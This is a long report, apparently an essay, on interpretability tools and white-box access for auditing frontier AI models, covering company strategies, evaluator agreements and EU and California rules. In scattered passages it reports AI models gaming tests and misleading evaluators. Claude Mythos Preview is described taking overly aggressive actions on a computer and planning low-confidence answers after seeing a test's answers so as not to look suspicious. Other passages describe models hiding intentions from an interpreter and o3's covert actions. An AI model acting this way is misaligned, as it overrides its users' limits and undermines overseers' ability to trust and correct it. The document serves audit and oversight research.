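Some researchers think these teams are giving up too soon. One commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* argued that curiosity drives the most important discoveries and that almost nobody can foresee their uses. The commenter said Newton and Darwin could not have planned their work around its later applications, especially if they had considered only projects likely to prove useful within ten years. Another commenter replied that the vast majority of progress comes from small improvements, and that people can greatly reduce the risks of AI without understanding intelligence from first principles. A long-standing critic of the field called its disappointing results entirely foreseeable and attributed its long dominance partly to a culture of "genius worship".

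*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* raises a different objection, that practical tests change what kind of research survives. An interpretability method takes more work than a black-box one, so it has to improve the measured result enough to justify the effort. Researchers will keep methods that do this and drop those that mainly improve understanding. Google DeepMind's team leaves some room for exploration, but its requirement to end with a proxy task does little to answer the objection, because some insights may not improve any task for years.

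The disagreement depends partly on whether networks can be fully reverse-engineered. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of Goodfire argued that the outlook was much better than he had feared. According to thezvi's *I Can See Everything*, Cammarata thinks researchers misread the main evidence that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neurons. He tentatively estimated that about 90% of the neuron signals he examined in Qwen3-32B, an open model, have one main function.

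Several OpenAI employees celebrated the work, and one thought it might be remembered as a major moment in scientific history. Another observer noticed that the loudest praise came from people outside interpretability and that specialists were calmer. thezvi considers the result important but warns that the supposed jump from 1.7% to 90% readable neurons rests on two figures that aren't comparable. Goodfire sells interpretability tools, so it benefits from optimism about the field. Even if every neuron had one clear function, researchers would still have to work out how thousands of them combine to produce a decision.

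If Cammarata is right, his argument weakens Google DeepMind's case more than Anthropic's. Google DeepMind's team changed direction partly because complete reverse-engineering seemed out of reach, though it never claimed this was impossible. Lindsey, writing two months after Cammarata, mostly cites urgency. Better prospects for full understanding in several years wouldn't help a team that has to investigate an incident this month.

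### Teams and fellowships

Information on the size of these teams is limited. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), which used attribution graphs to study Claude 3.5 Haiku, lists 27 authors. That suggests how much labour such a project can take, though some of them may have contributed only briefly. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) estimates that the equivalent of 30 to 60 full-time staff work on pragmatic interpretability across the whole field. With so few specialists, many companies would struggle to hire even a small team.

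Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that by the end of November 2026, the company had moved dozens of technical employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 others. The first group came mainly from the teams that handle pretraining, reinforcement learning and running models. Anthropic didn't announce how many would work on interpretability, but engineers from those teams could help make white-box methods routine because they know how to save activations from a training run or attach a monitor to a live model. Anthropic also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, which gives safety staff more time to prepare their tools.

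At Anthropic, interpretability and alignment work often share people and projects. The work on activation oracles appeared on the company's alignment blog, and the interpretability team also posted it on its own site in December 2025. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* credits Lindsey's team with the steering experiments in the Sonnet 4.5 audit. Lindsey was also first author of the attribution-graph paper and wrote the team's new priorities.

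When the researchers who build a method also use it in audits, the lag between publication and use is probably shorter, because they can use the method while it is still awkward for anyone else to operate. But the method may then depend on a few people, and a researcher who spent a year building a tool may trust its output too much. Having someone from another team repeat part of the analysis would help with both problems.

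Skills also move between companies. Callum McDougall, for example, is listed as an author of both Anthropic's attribution-graph paper and Google DeepMind's strategy post.

The Anthropic Fellows Program brings in more researchers. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a Fellows project that improved the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, a tool that reads concepts from a model's middle layers and presents them as words. A Jacobian is a matrix that shows how small changes in one set of numbers affect another. The original lens averages Jacobians from $N$ token positions, all with equal weight:

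$$J = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} J_i$$

Some positions give very noisy results that distort the average. The new version, the J++ lens, sorts the activations at each layer into clusters, fits a separate Jacobian $J_k$ to each, and combines them with learned weights:

$$J_{++} = \sum_k w_k J_k$$

In practice, the weights mostly remove the clusters that give poor results. Suppose three clusters of equal size give values of 5, 5 and −4 for one entry of the matrix. The plain average is 2, but without the third cluster it is 5.

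The result is still a single matrix for each layer, so J-lens users can switch without learning a new procedure. Ayonrinde's team also released the code, the finished lenses and an interactive demo. In another Fellows project, Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026) developed Anthropic's turn-averaged SAE, described in *Circuits Updates*. Anthropic asks readers to treat these updates like preliminary results that a colleague shares at a lab meeting. Even so, they suggest that temporary researchers can make the kind of practical improvements that Orgad and colleagues say academic publishing undervalues.

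### Skills for plain-language tools and auditing agents

Interpretability has become difficult to follow even for interested outsiders. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* lists methods for the writer's own reference and calls the field "more intimidating than ever" because of its jargon. The labels on a tool's output can also mislead. When Claude Mythos Preview took overly aggressive actions on a computer, Anthropic's researchers found active SAE features for security risks and unsafe code. Suppressing these features made the model more aggressive, apparently because they had helped it recognise what it should avoid. Auditors need to know that a feature's name doesn't reveal how the model uses it, and how to find out by experiment.

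Activation oracles and NLAs give their results in ordinary sentences, so someone who has never worked with features or graphs can read them. The auditor's task is then closer to assessing a witness. Auditors have to check whether the transcript alone would suggest the same claim, whether the claim recurs in other samples, and what the tool reports on harmless examples.

In one case, Mythos Preview came across the answers to a test. The plain-language tool described a plan to give the right answer with low confidence because high confidence would look suspicious. The model did answer this way, which makes the explanation more credible but doesn't rule out an honest reason for the low confidence.

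Astral Codex Ten describes several ways that models trained to interpret activations can fail. They may guess when they can't interpret something, or miss misbehaviour unlike anything in their training. The interpreter is often a copy of the model under investigation, and a copy of a deceptive model might not report the deception. A different model might be more independent but worse at understanding the activations. If developers keep training a model until the interpreter stops reporting bad intentions, the model may learn to represent them in a way the interpreter can't read. Auditors therefore have to be careful about which findings they pass on for use in training.

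Fluent text can also be too convincing. A sentence such as "I should hide this from the user" looks like a confession, whereas a feature labelled "deception" with a strength of 0.3 obviously needs interpretation, even though both are outputs of an imperfect tool. Because NLAs get specific details wrong more often than right, new auditors should practise with them on examples with known answers before using them on a commercial model.

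Auditing agents do much of the reading and questioning, while people choose the scenarios, set up the tools and check the conclusions. Agents often fail to use a tool well even when it returns useful evidence, so the setup can matter as much as the tool itself. A person who reads only the agent's final report may not notice that it followed its first guess and ignored the rest of the evidence. Reading a sample of complete investigations, including some in which the agent found nothing, would help catch this.

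A company could therefore train many of its auditors in experimental design and weighing evidence, and employ only a few interpretability specialists. It would still need those specialists for every new model, to rebuild the tools and notice when a tool stops working.

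## Commercial incentives and outside auditors' access

A company that employs interpretability specialists still needs a reason to assign them to audits and another to publish what they find, and both reasons are partly commercial. Outside auditors can read a commercial model's activations only if its developer lets them.

### What developers gain and what they risk

Debugging is the best-documented benefit to developers. An NLA led Anthropic to the faulty translations behind Opus 4.6's language switching, which showed the company how to fix a defect in its product. OpenAI's November 2026 agreement with Goodfire has a similar aim. thezvi reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that the work will mainly cover monitoring training runs, debugging and alignment, and that its primary audience is OpenAI's own researchers. Developers benefit from debugging even if no outsider hears about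 it, so it gives them more reason to use interpretability methods than to publish the results.

Reputation is a reason for developers to publish. In a reply to a critic, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, listed the company's reports and long model cards among the things it had done for safety at a high commercial cost (thezvi reproduces the list). Amodei also described a "race to the top", in which a leading company raises standards across the industry by showing that responsible development is possible. He was defending his company's record, and the cards contain much besides interpretability. The idea that white-box results in particular improve a developer's reputation is conjecture.

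The effect on customers is also conjecture. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* that users, investors and insurers need reliable ways to verify safety claims, which suggests that a thorough audit could help sell a model. But a customer may care only that someone audited the model, not whether the auditor examined its activations. The paper has several authors from METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which would all benefit from more demand for audits.

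Release deadlines discourage slow tests. Amodei says that Anthropic had Mythos-class models in February 2026 but did not make them generally available until June, when it had stronger safeguards against cyberattacks. He thinks the company probably lost much of a several-month lead as a result. Developers will therefore sometimes delay a release for a safeguard with an obvious purpose. Deadlines may also have led developers to drop white-box work, but the audits discussed so far include no documented case of this.

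Secrecy has had a clearer effect. Anthropic removed a lot of material from METR's November 2026 report on how fast the company's research is accelerating. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, as saying that the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster. He accepted that the cuts made METR's work harder to check. Interpretability findings can raise the same problem, because explaining an odd behaviour may require the developer to describe its training data.

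Developers also have to consider what outside reviewers will publish. In May, METR (2026) published its review of the automated research section of Anthropic's February risk report, and wrote that it expected Anthropic to update the public version. A developer can also influence how an awkward finding is presented. According to RBC-Ukraine's *Контроль замість безпеки*, which relays reporting by Reuters, OpenAI changed the structure, tone and emphasis of the outside report on the Hugging Face attack and removed non-public data. The researchers said their main conclusions stayed the same.

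Legal risk is also growing. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California has sued OpenAI over what the state's attorney general describes as 80 incidents showing a "loss of control". A developer might reasonably worry about publishing an NLA text that reads like a confession, since a court could take it more literally than a researcher would. This is conjecture, but such a worry would give developers a reason to use NLAs privately and publish only selected results.

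### Goodfire's business

Goodfire began in 2024, according to Contrary Research, and is the best-known company that specialises in interpretability. Sequoia Capital's *Mapping the Mind of a Neural Net* describes its work as understanding, auditing and editing neural networks, and mentions a project with the Arc Institute on models trained on DNA. Its work with Rakuten has reached production. According to notes on a podcast with two Goodfire employees, *The First Mechanistic Interpretability Frontier Lab*, the system checks text token by token for personal information while the model runs, to keep private data from going where it shouldn't. The Arc Institute project helps scientists study a model and the Rakuten project adds a privacy feature to a product, so neither is a safety audit.

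Goodfire's agreement with OpenAI is much closer to audit work. Goodfire's researchers will work inside OpenAI and use the company's platform to analyse the internal state of OpenAI's models. This is the clearest case of a leading developer giving outsiders white-box access, although thezvi thinks it looks much like contract work. Goodfire will publish some of what it learns, but its main job is to help OpenAI's researchers improve their models.

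The two companies' relationship also makes it harder to treat Goodfire as an independent auditor. According to a report in The Information cited by thezvi, OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and Goodfire turned it down. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence. Still, a supplier has a financial reason to avoid embarrassing a client that might buy it.

Neuronpedia is a free website where anyone can look up features in open models, see which texts activate them and try steering, but an auditor can't use it to inspect a commercial model whose weights are secret. Transluce, a non-profit research lab, doesn't need to sell a product as a company does, though it still depends on funders and on developers' cooperation. OpenAI has asked Transluce to examine the quality and coverage of its alignment tests, which may not require access to activations.

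### The claim that most neurons are interpretable

Goodfire has a commercial interest in Cammarata's October 2026 claim that about 90% of the neuron signals in Qwen3-32B have one main job. He counted each neuron's positive and negative activity as separate signals. He estimated that another 7% have two related jobs and that 2 to 4% are not yet understood.

Cammarata thinks researchers mistook a neuron's related meanings for unrelated ones. In his account, which thezvi quotes, a neuron starts by detecting one pattern and then adds related ones. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". He also re-examined a neuron in an image model that had seemed to respond to both cats and cars, and concluded that it detects a V shape found in both.

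Cammarata writes that calling a neuron a mixture of concepts often just means the observer hasn't found the right explanation yet. He may be right, but his claim is hard to refute, because a patient researcher can often think of a description broad enough to cover any set of examples. One of his more convincing examples is a neuron that responded to "pr" and also to some apparently random strings in web addresses. When he decoded the strings, he found that they contained "pr" words, a pattern he could not have created by choosing a vague description.

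A fair test would be to give the description to someone who has not seen the examples and ask them to predict which new passages will activate the neuron. If the predictions are no better than those made from a description of a different neuron, the description is too vague to be useful.

Even a correct estimate would leave an auditor with gaps. Suppose that 3% of neurons are unexplained and a decision depends on 50 neurons chosen at random. The chance that the auditor can explain all of them is

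$$0.97^{50} \approx 22\%$$

Cammarata expects the gaps to shrink, because each explained neuron limits what its neighbours could mean. He calls it "highly speculative" that this approach might be most of what interpretability needs. He also considers "deception" only a useful starting point, because the parts of a model that contribute to deceptive behaviour probably have a finer structure. A complete list of neurons therefore might not include one that an auditor could monitor for deception.

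Cammarata reports similar results for models with up to trillions of parameters, such as Kimi K3, and leaves the details to a companion paper. Goodfire's potential customers care most about these models, so the companion paper will be more important for audits than the results on Qwen.

### How a buyer could check a supplier

A supplier of interpretability tools earns money when customers adopt them, and it can choose demonstrations in which the tools work well. Customers can't easily notice failures, because a model's hidden goal stays hidden if the tool misses it. A supplier can therefore overstate how ready its tools are without intending to mislead anyone.

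Goodfire has been more candid about its tools than these incentives might suggest. According to the podcast notes, classifiers using SAE features sometimes do worse than classifiers using raw activations, including when detecting personal information and harmful intent. Before Cammarata's claim, Goodfire's chief technology officer, Dan Balsam, predicted in The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico* that no single tool would win and that researchers would need different tools for different parts of a network.

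A buyer with enough resources could run its own blind test. It would plant flaws in some copies of its model, leave other copies alone, and ask the supplier to say which are flawed and how. A second team would examine the same copies for the same length of time by prompting them and searching the training data. The supplier's tool is worth paying for only if it finds flaws the second team misses, or finds the same flaws for less money.

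The test needs more harmless copies than a buyer might expect. If the supplier correctly clears all 20 harmless copies, its true rate of false alarms could still be as high as 14%, because a tool with that rate would clear all 20 about 5% of the time:

$$(1 - 0.14)^{20} \approx 0.05$$

The buyer could also apply the tool to a network with random weights, which has learned nothing. If the tool produces equally convincing labels there, the labels may describe patterns in the input text instead of anything the model has learned.

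### What each level of access permits

Outside auditors can't try most of these methods unless they have more than an ordinary user's access.

| Access | What an auditor can do | What remains out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| Public interface | Hold conversations and run behavioural tests | Raw reasoning, if the developer summarises it; the model without its safeguards |
| Extended black-box access | Read raw reasoning, write the start of replies, test unreleased snapshots | Any direct evidence about the model's internal state |
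| Reading activations | Apply probes, SAEs and NLAs | Tests of whether a concept affects behaviour |
| Reading and changing activations | Steer the model as well | Experiments that require retraining the model |
| Weights, with enough computing power | Train new tools, plant flaws, repeat the developer's white-box analyses | The history of how the model learned a behaviour |
| Training data and snapshots | Search for causes and compare stages of training | Internal state, unless the auditor can also run the snapshots with white-box tools |

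An auditor can have access to a model's training data without its weights, and the data may be the more useful of the two, as it was in Anthropic's experiments with the Haiku model.

The developer can keep the model's weights on its own computers and run the auditor's code there, so the auditor doesn't need to take a copy away. Brundage and colleagues suggest sharing the most sensitive information on site with only part of the auditing team, under a strict confidentiality agreement.

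Activations can still reveal trade secrets. For a standard transformer, the usual design for language models, the number of parameters $N$ is roughly

$$N \approx 12\,L\,d^2$$

where $L$ is the number of layers and $d$ is the length of an activation. An auditor who can see 60 layers with 5,000 numbers each can estimate that the model has about 18 billion parameters. The formula doesn't work for models that use only some of their parameters for each token, but the number and size of the layers would still interest a competitor. The developer could hide these details by giving the auditor only the text from an NLA. The auditor would then have to trust that the developer had trained the NLA properly and applied it to the right model.

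### The embedded-evaluator pledges

On September 12, 2026, Amodei pledged that Anthropic would bring in outside evaluators with access similar to an employee's. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged to match this. Amodei wanted evaluators to be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI said that they should have "editorial independence". In negotiations, however, both companies were still seeking strict control over publications as of October 5, according to The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*. They worried that evaluators could take secrets to rivals. Proposals included having the developer's employees watch the evaluators work and barring evaluators from working at two developers at once.

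Anthropic chose the consulting company Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, with Faculty, Accenture's AI business, leading the work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay for the work directly. Accenture also has a large commercial interest in Claude. In December 2025, Anthropic announced a joint business group with Accenture and plans to train about 30,000 Accenture staff to use its models (Anthropic, 2025). A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developers they assess. RBC-Ukraine reports that more than 200 people have signed an open letter calling for full independence, broad access and protection against retaliation by the companies.

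In October, Anthropic gave METR the broadest access either company has announced. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have office space, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. Anthropic can require narrow redactions, which METR can dispute in public, but it can't veto METR's findings. Evaluators on Anthropic's lowest tier of access still need its approval to publish. METR takes no payment for its work and relies on donations, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, though developers let it use their models for free.

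It is unclear whether METR's access to Anthropic includes activations. If Anthropic's risk teams can run NLAs on a new model, METR may be able to as well. But Anthropic has withheld the model's architecture, and an auditor who doesn't know the number or size of the layers would struggle to build an independent tool.

OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on November 16. Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months to assess whether models could secretly work against their developer, and whether the reasoning behind such behaviour would be detectable. White-box methods are well suited to the second question because Astra was good at controlling what it wrote in its reasoning. Apollo will have access to training snapshots, but it's unclear whether that includes their activations. METR's access to a large reinforcement-learning run includes "sampling"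 snapshots, which may only mean generating text with them.

| Evaluator and developer | Task | Who pays | White-box access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faculty, at Anthropic | Model evaluations and adversarial testing | Anthropic | Not established |
| METR, at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and company practices | METR's donors | Not established; architecture off limits |
| SecureBio, at Anthropic | Review of the chemical and biological weapons chapter of a risk report | Not established | Not established |
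| Apollo Research, at OpenAI | Whether models could secretly subvert their developer | Not established | Not established |
| METR, at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | METR's donors | Not established |
| Transluce, at OpenAI | Quality of alignment tests | Not established | Not established |
| Goodfire, at OpenAI | Monitoring and debugging of training runs | Not established | Yes |

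thezvi welcomes OpenAI's agreements but argues that they fall well short of Altman's pledge. The evaluators have no access to the company's internal chat, can speak only to certain employees, and have not been asked to check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired made similar objections. One of them, Mikita Balesni, described outside auditors negotiating over small improvements in access even though Altman had already promised access like an employee's.

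OpenAI may redact confidential information from Apollo's reports, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but it may not redact a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. It can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If an employee told Apollo that an NLA had found signs of deception and OpenAI wouldn't confirm it, Apollo would need enough access to obtain the result itself in order to publish the finding.

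### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR reviewed Anthropic's safety arguments before it had staff inside the company. For its first review, it received internal documents, written answers to its questions and interviews with key employees (METR, 2025). In March 2026, it reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk that Opus 4.6 would commit sabotage. The report drew partly on interpretability, and METR found that it generally represented the evidence clearly (METR, 2026). METR's account of the non-public evidence lists an unredacted copy of the report, a draft internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions (METR, 2026).

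With this material, METR could check whether Anthropic's conclusions followed from its reported interpretability results, but it would have needed access to activations to repeat the measurements. For example, a reviewer who reads that an SAE feature for deception was inactive can ask how Anthropic chose the feature but can't look for a better one.

In autumn 2026, METR reviewed another Anthropic risk report. According to thezvi, METR questioned the methodology but agreed that the risk was low. It is unclear whether METR could check the interpretability evidence this time. Its agreement about the risk is not enough to validate that evidence, because a reviewer might consider the risk low for other reasons, such as the model's limited capabilities. METR's evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 does not help validate the evidence either, because its summary explicitly excludes the model's alignment,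 according to Tom's Guide.

How much outsiders can learn from METR's work has also varied. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covered four developers, and METR stated that, with exceptions marked in the report, it had left out no important information at their request. Deeper access gave METR better evidence for its November report on Anthropic's research speed, but readers were less able to check that evidence. As thezvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, some of the findings that most influenced the November report's conclusions about risk were redacted.

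### Whether access or expertise is the tighter limit

Lack of access currently limits independent white-box audits of commercial models more than lack of specialists does. Hiring more specialists would not help an auditor who can only send prompts. Goodfire and Transluce both have interpretability researchers, but only Goodfire clearly has permission to read a leading developer's activations, and it works mainly for that developer.

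If developers gave outside auditors more access, expertise and time would soon become the limit. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs says that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". A rough calculation supports him. Reading 50 NLA explanations takes about 75 minutes, so six people doing only this for a 40-hour week could cover 192 transcripts. Anthropic has searched several hundred thousand in a single audit. The six would have to rely on AI models for most of the reading.

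Skilled outsiders can also find serious problems without white-box access. In 2025, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found two security flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the testers first thought the product's defences made the flaws useless to attackers. They then combined the flaws with a technique for hijacking AI agents. The resulting attack, which did not depend on reading activations, worked about half the time.

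Anyone can download the weights of open models, so these models can help show whether outside auditors are limited by more than access. Researchers have tested interpretability methods on Llama, Qwen and Gemma, but mostly to study the methods. If access were the only obstacle, outside auditors would already be using white-box methods routinely on each major open release. It isn't clear that any do, which suggests that they also lack the money, the staff or a good enough reason to try.

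## Laws, codes and audit standards

A law or an audit standard could give outside auditors access to a model's activations and give developers a reason to use white-box methods themselves. Even with full access, an auditor may still run only black-box tests. EU rules already provide for access, but they let developers and evaluators decide when white-box evidence is necessary.

### The EU Code of Practice

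The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk", which roughly means large-scale harm from the most advanced models. The Code of Practice describes how they can meet these duties. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*, the Code is voluntary, and following it is not conclusive evidence that a developer has complied with the Act.

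Measure 3.2 of the safety chapter, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (July 2025), commits signatories to "at least state-of-the-art model evaluations". Its examples include benchmarks, adversarial testing, model organisms and simulations, but not interpretability. Because these are only examples, the measure permits white-box evidence but does not require or specifically recommend it.

Appendix 3.4 requires that evaluation teams have adequate access to the model, including, "as appropriate", its activations, gradients (which show how small changes in the model's numbers affect its output) and logits (the raw scores it gives to possible next tokens). Appendix 3.5 extends this requirement to independent outside evaluators, whom the developer must normally involve in its risk assessment. After release, outside evaluators are entitled to less access. Measure 3.5 gives them the most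 capable version on the market, its chains of thought and a version with the fewest safeguards, but doesn't mention activations.

Much therefore depends on the word "appropriate", which the glossary defines as "suitable and necessary" for assessing or reducing the risk. A developer can reasonably argue that testing whether a model can help build a weapon doesn't require reading its activations. That argument is weaker for loss of control, one of four risks that every signatory must assess. The Code's definition of deception includes a model that detects an evaluation and underperforms, and Appendix 3.2 requires techniques that minimise the risk of deception during tests. Steering against evaluation awareness is one such technique, but the appendix's examples also include fine-tuning and prompt engineering, so a developer might comply without reading activations.

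The Code could require more over time without a change to its text, because it defines the state of the art as the forefront of research, beyond what developers already accept as best practice. If regulators came to regard NLAs or steering as state of the art for detecting hidden misalignment, a signatory that used neither would have to defend its choice. The Signatory Taskforce, chaired by the EU's AI Office, is one place to settle such questions. The European Commission says the group exists to help signatories apply the Code coherently.

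The Code also gives regulators more information about adoption than the public gets. Before release, each signatory must send the AI Office a report describing its evaluations and the access it gave internal and external evaluators. The AI Office can therefore learn whether anyone had access to activations even if the system card doesn't mention it. The public is entitled only to a summary, from which the developer may remove commercially sensitive details.

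The Code suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations, which would leave time to train an NLA and check its output on examples with known answers.

It is hard to tell whether the Code has affected adoption. Anthropic reported interpretability pilots in May 2025, two months before the Code's final text, so the Code can't have been the company's original reason for using these methods in audits.

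### The Commission's power to inspect models

The European Commission can also examine a model itself. This power took effect on August 2, 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 92*. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the details. It entered into force on August 10, according to the institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

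Under the regulation, the Commission may demand access to a model's weights and permission to "inspect and modify the system state" while the model runs. It may ask for everything that the developer's employees can use. Evaluators could then apply probes, SAEs and NLAs, and steer the model. The developer may not impose constraints that materially impede the evaluation, and the Commission can tell it to stop logging what the evaluators do. The access must suit the aims of the evaluation, so the Commission would still need a reason to look at activations.

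This power lets the Commission gather white-box evidence but doesn't require developers to produce any. The Commission would also need people who can use the access. It may appoint independent experts, but must consider any contracts they have had with an AI developer in at least the previous 12 months. Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire all signed agreements with OpenAI in November 2026. Those agreements don't automatically disqualify them, but the Commission may find that many people with relevant experience have ties to the companies it wants to investigate.

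### California's laws

California's SB 53 requires large developers to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework (quoted in METR, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, 2025). Among other things, the framework must explain how the developer decides whether a model has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, but this clause lets the developer choose the test.

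Because developers must "comply with" their own frameworks, a voluntary method could still become a required one. If a developer committed in its framework to a white-box check before every release, it would be legally required to run that check. A cautious company might therefore run the check but leave it out of the framework, particularly while the method is changing quickly.

The governor approved SB 813 on September 9, 2026, according to GovBuddy's *SB 813*, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027. Sen. Jerry McNerney's office describes it as a "voluntary flexible framework" for independent verification organisations, which will assess AI models and systems. The office says these organisations must "use credible methodologies" and remain independent of the companies they assess. Its description neither requires nor excludes white-box methods.

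An earlier, more ambitious version of the bill would have created a commission to write both minimum standards and advanced ones reflecting "emerging best practices", according to a California State Assembly committee analysis. The advanced standards could have recommended white-box evidence without requiring it of everyone. McNerney's office says the state will instead convene working groups to help identify safety standards, so developers and auditors may still be able to propose something similar.

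### Making white-box access the state of the art

The argument that auditors need more than black-box access predates all these rules. In January 2024, Casper and Ezell set out the limitations of black-box audits and argued that interpretability tools help auditors diagnose problems. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access to Maintain State of the Art* (2026), written with the auditing organisation AVERI, proposes two ways to put this argument into practice. EU guidelines could state that the "state of the art" includes white-box access, or the US government could include such access in the evaluation frameworks for AI that it buys for high-stakes uses, under sections 1533 and 1535 of the 2026 defence authorisation act.

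Apollo thinks outside evaluators should always receive raw chains of thought, intermediate activations, a version of the model with fewer safeguards, and permission to fine-tune the model. It argues that evaluation awareness could otherwise undermine the aims of the EU Code, SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. Apollo carries out such evaluations, so it would benefit from the change.

The strongest experiment that Apollo cites used a model's written reasoning rather than its activations. In a project with OpenAI, Apollo edited the reasoning of OpenAI's reasoning model o3. Removing remarks about being tested raised the rate of covert actions from 13.2% to 24.2%, and inserting such remarks lowered it from 24.5% to 18.6%. This is good evidence that evaluators need to be able to edit a model's reasoning, which a developer could allow without revealing the model's internal state.

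On activations, Apollo cites Anthropic's tests of Mythos Preview, which found unstated evaluation awareness in 6.5% of cases and stated awareness in 0.8%. If those figures are roughly right, someone reading the chain of thought would miss most of it. But the 6.5% comes from probes and a text tool, and nobody can check it directly.

Apollo also proposes parity, meaning that outside evaluators should get access equivalent to what the developer's own evaluators used. If a developer steers its model to suppress evaluation awareness, outsiders should be able to do the same unless the developer can show that this is unnecessary. Parity alone could discourage developers from adopting white-box methods, because a company that never steers its models would not have to let outsiders steer them. Apollo's minimum level of access partly solves this, since it would apply whether or not the developer used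 white-box methods itself.

### Developers' own frameworks

By December 2025, twelve companies had published policies for managing severe risks from their models. METR's comparison of these policies identifies nine common elements, such as capability thresholds, protection of model weights and conditions for halting deployment. None of the nine is a commitment to a particular testing method, though individual policies can include commitments beyond these elements.

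Most of these policies focus on what a model can do. METR lists weapons of mass destruction, automated AI research and cyber operations as the main threats covered by version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. It lists biological and chemical threats, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement for version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework also covers harmful manipulation and misalignment. Anthropic replaced its policy in February 2026, so this comparison describes the rules in force during its first audits with SAE features, not its current rules.

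The threats listed in a developer's safety framework seem to be a poor guide to which methods the developer uses. Anthropic reported white-box alignment audits at a time when its policy did not list misalignment as a threat. Google DeepMind's framework covered misalignment, but the company has not clearly reported any audit of this kind.

White-box methods can also help with capability thresholds. In seven of the twelve policies, developers commit to drawing out a model's full abilities during tests, so that it doesn't appear less dangerous than it is. Anthropic checked for this problem in its steering experiments with biology questions. A developer could adopt that check under an existing capability framework without first writing new rules about misalignment.

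### Four levels of assurance

Audit standards can also specify how much confidence an audit should provide. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), each with its own access and methods. Their cost estimates are very rough, and their dates for the higher levels depend on heavy investment.

| Level | Length | Access to models | What the audit can detect | Feasible | Cost |
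|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Black-box, with chains of thought, logits and several snapshots | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal | Now | $300,000–600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Partial access to internal information; safeguards removable | Careless practice and selective reporting | Early to mid-2026 | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models, plus training data | Most concealment and major undisclosed training runs | Possibly early 2027 | Several million dollars a year |
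| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | As AAL-3, plus tamper-evident records and hardware checks | Deliberate deception by the company | Possibly late 2027 | Several million dollars a year |

Interpretability becomes a standard part of the audit at AAL-3, which calls for "comprehensive interpretability research". At AAL-2, auditors may use some access to a model's internal state to check whether it is deliberately underperforming. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for all developers of the most capable models and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones, so their near-term recommendations do not include routine white-box audits.

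An AAL-3 conclusion is supposed to be "highly likely to be true", but access alone can't justify that confidence, because nobody has measured how often white-box methods find hidden flaws in commercial models. AAL-3 auditors would also have the training data, and the experiments with the Haiku model suggest they might learn more from that data than from the activations.

Under the proposal, if a company withholds access without adequate justification, auditors should draw an adverse inference, as financial auditors do. For example, an auditor who asked for activations to investigate a suspicious test result and didn't get them would report lower confidence in the model's safety, so the refusal would count against the developer.

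### Evidence that decision-makers can understand

A sound white-box result is of little use if the person deciding on a release misunderstands it. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) propose making that person's understanding something an auditor can assess. They worry that a coherent safety document no longer proves that anybody understands it, because developers work under time pressure and increasingly use AI to write these documents.

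The method has two parts. The Understanding Basis explains why the safety argument holds together, what evidence supports it, whether its simplifications are "true enough" for the decision and how the argument compares with outside knowledge. In the Personal Understanding Statement, the decision-maker claims to understand the decision, its framing, the system in its context and the safety argument. Tests then check whether the decision-maker can explain, reason about, predict from, challenge and revise each of these. The decision-maker also records what remains unclear and whether it matters.

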